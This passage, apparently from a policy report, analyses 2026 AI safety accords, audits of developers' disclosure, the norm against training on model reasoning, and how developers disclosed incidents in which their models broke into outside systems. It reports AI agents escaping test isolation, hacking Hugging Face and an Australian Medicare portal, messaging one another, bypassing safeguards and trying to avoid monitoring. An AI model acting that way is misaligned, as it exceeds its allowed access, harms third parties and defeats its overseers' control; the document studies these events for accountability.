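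The wording about hacking clearly comes from earlier incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

The most important words in the accord are probably "as intended", because each company decides what its own monitoring is intended to do. Suppose one developer designs its monitoring to review every action a model takes in testing, and another designs its own to review one in a hundred. If both systems run as designed, both developers pass their audits. Companies with very different safety standards can therefore sign the accord, and an auditor's approval of one doesn't show how it compares with another.

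An audit of this kind could still be useful. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that top developers already had controls against cyber attack, but that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A competent outsider looking for this sort of failure might have found it before the breach.

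The accord is weaker as a norm of disclosure. It describes the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence, but the auditors report to a committee of the board, and none of the layers requires the company to publish anything. A developer could keep an audit that found serious faults within that committee and still comply fully, as long as it fixed them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They did not specify how often they would meet, what would happen if they disagreed, or which body would write the standards. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might write them. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

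The accord set no timetable and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as "deliberately light-touch". Amodei, who has campaigned to slow frontier development, told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words, but the two men probably had different next steps in mind.

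### From the accord to the auditor deadline

The oversight soon took the form of a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord, while Emil Michael, a defence official, builds a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

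This system comes from the government, not the signatories, and it covers incident reporting, which the accord's four layers do not require. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force had already taken its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. That week, its leaders told developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But participants at the 15 October meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and it is unclear what the task force would do to a company that reported an incident late.

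Deadlines were set on 3 December, after the task force met all six signatories. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report the main one in *The strongest AI bills yet*: each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) lists the rest in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is also to form its internal team and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

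The commitment to a board review is less firm. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The auditor deadline is useful because a breach will be easy to see, provided that the companies name their auditors. But the companies can easily meet it without achieving much, since, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also a little odd that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check. Because those standards are internal, six companies could adopt six different minimums.

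Reports differ on whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate, since no one has named a consequence. Congress may set consequences. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the measures in the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months.

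### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts transatlantic discussions, then ran confidential talks and turned them into ten principles, which it published on 4 December (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, for a fair distribution of its benefits, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. They also call on developers to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

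It is not entirely clear whether the companies signed the principles or only helped to develop them. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls those companies and Microsoft signatories. The principles carry no penalties and, by the foundation's account, do not prescribe a system of regulation. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could quote the principles back at the companies. This is a modest form of enforcement, and it is harder to apply when the promise is as general as honesty.

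### The common core and the gaps

| Agreement | Who joined | Notable absentees | Main duties | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, then 8 more; Apple in 2024 | xAI; Chinese developers | Test before release; protect weights; report publicly | Nobody appointed | No penalty in the text |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a framework with thresholds; stop if risk stays above them | Each company; readers of the framework | No penalty |
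| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Western developers | Safety teams; testing; openness about limits | No public inspector; separate state rules apply | No penalty in the text |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI; Chinese developers | A channel for sharing flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The members | None announced |
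| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | More than two dozen; xAI for one chapter | Meta; Chinese developers | Assess listed dangers; report on models and serious incidents | EU AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon; Chinese developers | Controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Auditors whom each company hires | No penalty |
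| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | No definitive list of members | Ten general principles | Nobody appointed | No penalty |

Five of the seven texts commit developers to look for dangers in their own models, and the American and European ones all name cyber attack and biological weapons or biosecurity. Most also give outsiders some role, but that role varies widely. In 2023 the companies promised to have independent experts help test the models, whereas the accord's auditors assess a company's controls. Neither check replaces the other, because a company can have well-run controls and a dangerous model, or the reverse. The accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments on outside scrutiny but much weaker on public disclosure.

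Only the EU rules define a serious incident. Without a definition, developers can sincerely disagree about whether a model that escaped its test environment but did no damage counts as an incident. According to Stan's summary, the White House asked for early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues". Users jailbreak chatbots constantly, so developers who took this request literally would overwhelm the task force with reports.

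Developers have accepted even fewer duties toward one another. The companies promised in 2023 to share information across the industry, the Forum's members have their channel, and the accord's signatories have their meetings. But none of the voluntary texts clearly obliges a developer to warn another company that the developer's own model has broken into that company's systems. They also provide no way for one developer to complain that another has broken a commitment, or for the rest to judge the complaint. Developers that would retaliate against a breach therefore have no agreed way to establish that one has happened.

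### Did vague wording buy members?

There is some evidence that it did. Zuckerberg said he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Meta had rejected the detailed EU code a year earlier, and xAI had rejected two of its three chapters, but both signed the whole accord. Signing required fairly little change, because the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, according to Deutscher. The Dumfries principles are even vaguer, and companies that disagree sharply about safety helped to write them.

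Vagueness does not reliably attract members, since the accord is vague and has only six. Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU code and then declined the accord, a one-page text with no penalty, so strictness is an unlikely reason for their absence. The EU code is the most demanding text and has the most signatories, but this is weak evidence that companies accept strict terms. Companies that sell AI models in Europe must obey the AI Act whether they sign or not, so the code is a convenience for them, and many of the smaller signatories have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

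The Seoul commitments are a better test, because no law backed them. Twenty companies joined even though the commitments included a deadline, a required document and a promise to stop. But the commitments let each company decide how much danger is too much. The EU code gives developers much of the same freedom, and the accord gives them all of it through the words "as intended". So developers seem to have achieved wide membership mainly by letting each company set its own threshold. They did not also need to be vague about dates and procedures. The accord's signatories set no dates in September, and all six stayed in after accepting five dated commitments in December.

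## Have developers kept their disclosure promises?

Developers have kept some of their disclosure promises, mostly the ones that were easy or good for business. They tell the public a lot about what their models can do, but much less about risks, security and what they share with governments.

It is often hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. A company accused of breaking a clear promise usually replies that it didn't cover the case or meant something milder, so the dispute is about what the promise meant. Other promises are too vague to break. In 2023, for example, companies promised the White House to work on "advancing privacy", which almost any company can claim to have done.

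### What the audits found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked separately and agreed 76% of the time. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

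All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, probably because this also advertises the models. All but Apple listed inappropriate uses. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The average score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

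The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open companies are, whether or not they have promised to be. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the reporting of misuse. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

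That fall is partly due to changes in the method. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made some of the others stricter. It also added xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all scored below average. Without those three, the average would have been about 46. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their flagship model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of its risks when they released the model.

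The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice more broadly. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. It gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, arranged under 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. Companies did better in information sharing than in most other areas. They did worst on plans for controlling far more capable AI, where the best grade was a D+.

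| Developer | 2023 promises met (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | Information sharing (Future of Life Institute) | Overall (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | B- | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 | B- | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | Not graded | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded | Not graded |
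| Alibaba | Did not sign | 26 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 32 | D- | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 18 | D- | F |

### How much the scores mean

IBM has a mediocre score for keeping the White House commitments and a nearly perfect one on the transparency index, while OpenAI scores much better on the commitments than on the index. The main reason is that many of the index's indicators cover training data, computing and cost, which IBM discloses and OpenAI does not. OpenAI never promised the White House that it would disclose this information, so its index score of 35 is evidence of secrecy but not of broken promises.

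Indicators can also produce odd results. Four of Wang and colleagues' 30 questions concern labels for AI-generated audio and images, and companies that make no models for generating them pass all four automatically. Apple makes such models and failed all four. If it had made none, and nothing else had changed, its score would have doubled to 27%.

Scores also depend on how much each question counts. Wang and colleagues count every question equally, so public reporting, with seven questions, counts for more than twice as much as the security of model weights, with three. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators within an area and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct how a company got its grade. Two of its indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's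 survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence.

The biggest limitation is that all three audits rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues give a zero to a company with excellent security that it never describes, although only one of the eight White House promises required public reporting. The Future of Life Institute can also rate a company too highly, because it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and the next month an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

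Companies have responded unevenly to the audits. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports and got seven, down from 14 the year before. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Discussion of the draft scores raised the average among the 13 companies in the index by almost ten points, so a high score partly reflects a company's effort in answering. Five of nine companies returned the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. xAI did not, though it had answered every earlier survey.

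### Safety reports that came late or never

Three releases in 2025 tested the norm of publishing a system card with a new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without one. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it left out too much. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

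This is best described as a reinterpreted promise. In 2023, Google promised to publish reports on significant new public releases, but it treated an "experimental" release as falling outside that promise. The argument is weak because people were already using the model and the label did not protect them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and did not publish a system card for it. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI later put some of the model's safety scores on a public web page.

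OpenAI's explanation is better than Google's, since OpenAI already had more capable models and GPT-4.1 probably added little danger. But the commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then released, and GPT-4.1 was more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI's case depends on reading "frontier" as a standard that rises as models improve. The White House took a similar approach in the version it gave the September 2023 signatories, which covered models more powerful than each company's current best model.

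xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. Researchers at rival companies objected in public, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. xAI gave no official reason, though its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The model card came about six weeks after the release.

xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so the missing card breached a norm but not a promise. It did break a promise on its safety framework. In February 2025 it published a draft and said that it would publish a revised version within three months, but the revision took about six.

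The audits capture these cases only partly. The transparency index scores one flagship model per company. OpenAI's was o3, so the missing GPT-4.1 card did not lower the company's score. Google's was Gemini 2.5, and Google does not appear among the four companies that published risk tests at release.

### The allegations against OpenAI

A California law that took effect in January 2026 made some of these promises enforceable by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks edits to developers' policies, has since accused OpenAI of breaking this law more than once.

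The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cyber risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without extra safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model did not have it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

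Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, Fortune reported. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. This last objection is the strongest, because a company that explains its rule in the same report as the result can choose an explanation under which it complied.

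The second dispute is about disclosure. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document for California and the EU. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for cyber attack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier for any category. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

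OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber attack. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. So OpenAI regards the newer document mainly as a description of its work, while the Midas Project regards it as a list of things the company must do.

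OpenAI's reply is reasonable for cyber attack, since the public did get an assessment with an alarming result, though under another name. It works less well for manipulation, since OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the older framework in 2025. The charge is strongest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment for that risk either, so it can't fill the gap in the newer document. If Forlini's description of the framework is right, OpenAI broke a promise about a danger it had been warning about, either by assigning a tier privately and not reporting it or by skipping the assessment.

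The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for three violations. That amount is unlikely to change the decisions of such a large company, but a finding that it had broken the law might.

The law also has the side effect of rewarding vague rules unless someone sets a minimum level of detail. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." If a developer writes precise rules, critics can catch it breaking them more easily.

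### Promises that developers rewrote

A company can also change its promise before it has to keep it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. In some cases they made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

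Rewriting a pledge openly is more honest than ignoring it, and there are reasonable grounds for making it conditional, since a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently supported a slowdown, but only if several companies, including Chinese ones, stop together under verifiable terms. They have not specified what would trigger a pause or who would judge compliance. If every developer waits for the others, they can all continue indefinitely without breaking a promise.

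### The norm on readable reasoning

The norm against training on a model's written reasoning is meant to keep that reasoning accurate enough to monitor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader, often another model, receives only the answer or action, so training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. If the grader also receives the reasoning, the model can score higher by making it look innocent.

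The usual source for the norm is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several outside organizations. It gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. On hard tasks, current models need it as working memory. On easier tasks, they tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training can more easily remove this tendency.

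Korbak and colleagues asked developers to devise tests of how far outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask for a ban, and thought a developer might justifiably accept a small loss of monitorability if training on the reasoning made a model much better aligned. They also warned that firm commitments could rule out useful safety methods. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers.

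They declined to recommend showing users the model's reasoning, because embarrassing passages might create pressure to train the model to sound safe. This is an unusual case where more public disclosure could weaken a safety measure.

Anthropic has since reported exposing the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of several of its models to training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews these cases. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid this kind of training. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, near the end of training. A separate error exposed it in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. That error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

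Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error. A sample of that size would miss such an error only about once in 4,000 tries, though it would almost certainly miss an error affecting one sample in 10,000. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic was not relying much on readable reasoning in its safety case for these models.

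In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then disclosed that graders had also seen the reasoning during part of its recent models' training. It offered evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

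Neither company broke a clear promise, since the paper called only for care and openness. Both fell short on care, Anthropic more than once, but they were open about their errors. That is surprising, because outsiders could hardly have detected them. In the simple model of repeated cooperation, a developer has no reason to admit a breach that nobody else can see. Perhaps the companies disclosed these mistakes easily because they were accidental and did little obvious harm. The disclosures are still some of the best evidence that a norm can work without inspectors.

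The norm itself may need revising. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models to write more informative reasoning, which helped whether or not a model's monitorability had already degraded. The researchers don't yet know how well the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. If they survive, a flat rule against training on the reasoning would forbid something useful. A better rule might be to disclose any training that uses the reasoning, and never to reward a model merely for sounding harmless.

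### What changed developers' behaviour?

The clearest example involves the press and former employees, though it concerns conduct more than disclosure. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days chief executive Sam Altman apologised and the company began releasing former staff from the agreements. The pressure worked quickly because the documents were specific and the people affected were ones OpenAI needed to recruit and keep.

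Public criticism from rivals may have helped push xAI to publish its documentation for Grok 4, and press criticism may have done the same with Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since both companies published after being criticized. The timing doesn't prove much, however, because Google had said from the start that it would publish a model card, and xAI never explained its delay.

Audits have had some effect. Wang and colleagues found no public information on the security of model weights at 11 of 16 companies. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 described their security measures, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. But the leading developers scored in the middle of that index, and Wan and colleagues suspect such companies try to avoid ranking very low but see little benefit in ranking very high.

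Business customers may have a stronger influence on disclosure. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most open companies in the index, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Investors seem to have done little to encourage disclosure, at least in public.

Legislators have brought about more change than any of these. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* because of Californian and European rules, and the Midas Project, which could once only complain, can now allege a violation of law. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google had no such law to cite, and Google responded with a denial.

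Courts may matter next. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July breach. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that models had escaped. Four non-profits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that month, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out. Both suits rely on California's general unfair competition law, which applies even to companies that never signed a safety pledge.

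If the state wins, developers will have a strong reason to make their public statements accurate, but also a reason to make fewer of them. A developer that publishes nothing about its testing can't be caught misdescribing it, and Wan and colleagues already suspect that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because they fear lawsuits. Lawsuits over false statements will therefore improve disclosure only if something else, such as a legal duty to publish, deters developers from staying silent.

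## Who disclosed what after AI models broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly while the developers were testing how well the models could hack. All four companies have since admitted this, though sometimes a victim or a newspaper disclosed a breach first. The public learned of the breaches between one day and about seven weeks after the developers did. California's incident-reporting rules did not cover these breaches, so the developers largely decided for themselves when to disclose them.

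### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet realised that the agent was its own. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

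OpenAI published promptly, one day after the discovery, but it had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't and leaving each other messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

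OpenAI's statement of 21 July left all of this out. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true, but the team did so three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that a week after the statement, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests.

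OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company called the breach a "warning shot" and conceded that its training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind it. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) highlighted that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week, but OpenAI had promised the report in July, so the subpoena doesn't explain why the company published it.

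Some gaps remained. OpenAI referred to one affected company only as "Organization 1". In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site itself as early as May. OpenAI had mentioned the accounts in its August report, but said it had no evidence connecting that activity to the July breach.

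### One testing firm, four developers

OpenAI's July statement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and it encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The earliest dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified all three and suspended its hacking tests.

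Meta was the next developer to report a breach. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* carried a statement on 5 August in which Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside firm that runs hacking tests for several developers. Irregular had accidentally left the model with internet access. It is unclear whether Meta volunteered news of the breach. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, credits the news site The Information with the first report but dates it to 6 August, a day after CBS News carried Meta's statement. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

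The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had asked the model to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified its targets as real. Google contacted the affected companies, though the date is unknown.

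Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at Google, Anthropic and Meta, along with some of OpenAI's, came from the same problem, and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. The Hugging Face breach was separate, and in that case OpenAI's models defeated the isolation themselves. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the breaches that shared a cause are mostly about managing a supplier rather than how capable the models are, because they came from one badly configured test environment.

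If the four developers had made a joint announcement, the public could have known from the start that they had a common problem. Instead, the incidents looked like separate escapes. All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unknown whether they used its private channel to warn one another. Irregular did not alert them to the common problem until about two months after the May breaches.

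Meta blamed Irregular in its statement, but Irregular was probably not the only one at fault. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice, since they could have monitored the tests in real time.

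### The Medicare portal and the September disclosures

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises the source of this timeline, nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

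OpenAI's security team went back over "billions" of test and training runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, two weeks before OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, two weeks after the report.

OpenAI sent its warning to a poorly chosen address, one the agency keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The message itself was reasonable. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and it offered to brief the agency's security staff.

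The Australian government announced the breach on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems might also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

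People who find a weakness in a computer system normally let its owner fix it before making it public. That practice could justify the two-week delay between the email and the announcement, but not the 29 days before the email, when the owner didn't know there was anything to fix.

Within days, further disclosures showed that OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had tried to hack other websites, including some of the US government's. It is not known when the agents did this or when OpenAI noticed.

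The Anthropic test model's visa applications were public by mid-October, and in November California sued over the July breach. Australia set up a task force, and the Medicare breach has strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Made public | By whom | Withheld or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Early signs from late May; identified 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Early signs, until 26 August; name of one affected company |
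| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Meta: one organisation | May, according to Constantin | Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown | 5 August | Meta or The Information | Details, until a promised retrospective |
| OpenAI: Irregular's tests | May, according to Constantin | Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown | By August | OpenAI | Unknown |
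| OpenAI: six further incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-September | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Google: three companies | May | Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Everything, for about seven weeks |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government | Everything, for about six weeks |
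| OpenAI: 53 user images | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI and the press; order unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI: attempts on US government sites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI and the press; order unclear | Unknown |
| Anthropic: visa applications | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By mid-October | Unknown | Unknown |

### Tens of thousands of episodes

The cases in the table are a small part of what the developers were examining. *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Models had bypassed safeguards, left their test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. Many of these episodes were not public, and Mills's sources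 expected the total to grow.

The number is less alarming than it sounds. Some of the episodes came from stress tests, in which a developer deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most episodes are not known to have harmed anybody. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. At a rate of 2%, half a million runs would produce 10,000 episodes.

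The number of episodes also depends heavily on how an episode is defined. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 runs for real break-ins and found three, or about one in 47,000. In September, it reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape the test environment in 1.5% of runs of one kind of experiment, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. Neither figure is wrong, but either one alone would give a very misleading impression of the company's models.

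Mills also found disagreement about how much these episodes mattered. Some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face breach as a one-off caused by unusual tests on an unreleased model. Other executives and researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour, since the models are very persistent and find routes that nobody thought to block.

### Warnings inside OpenAI, and its pauses

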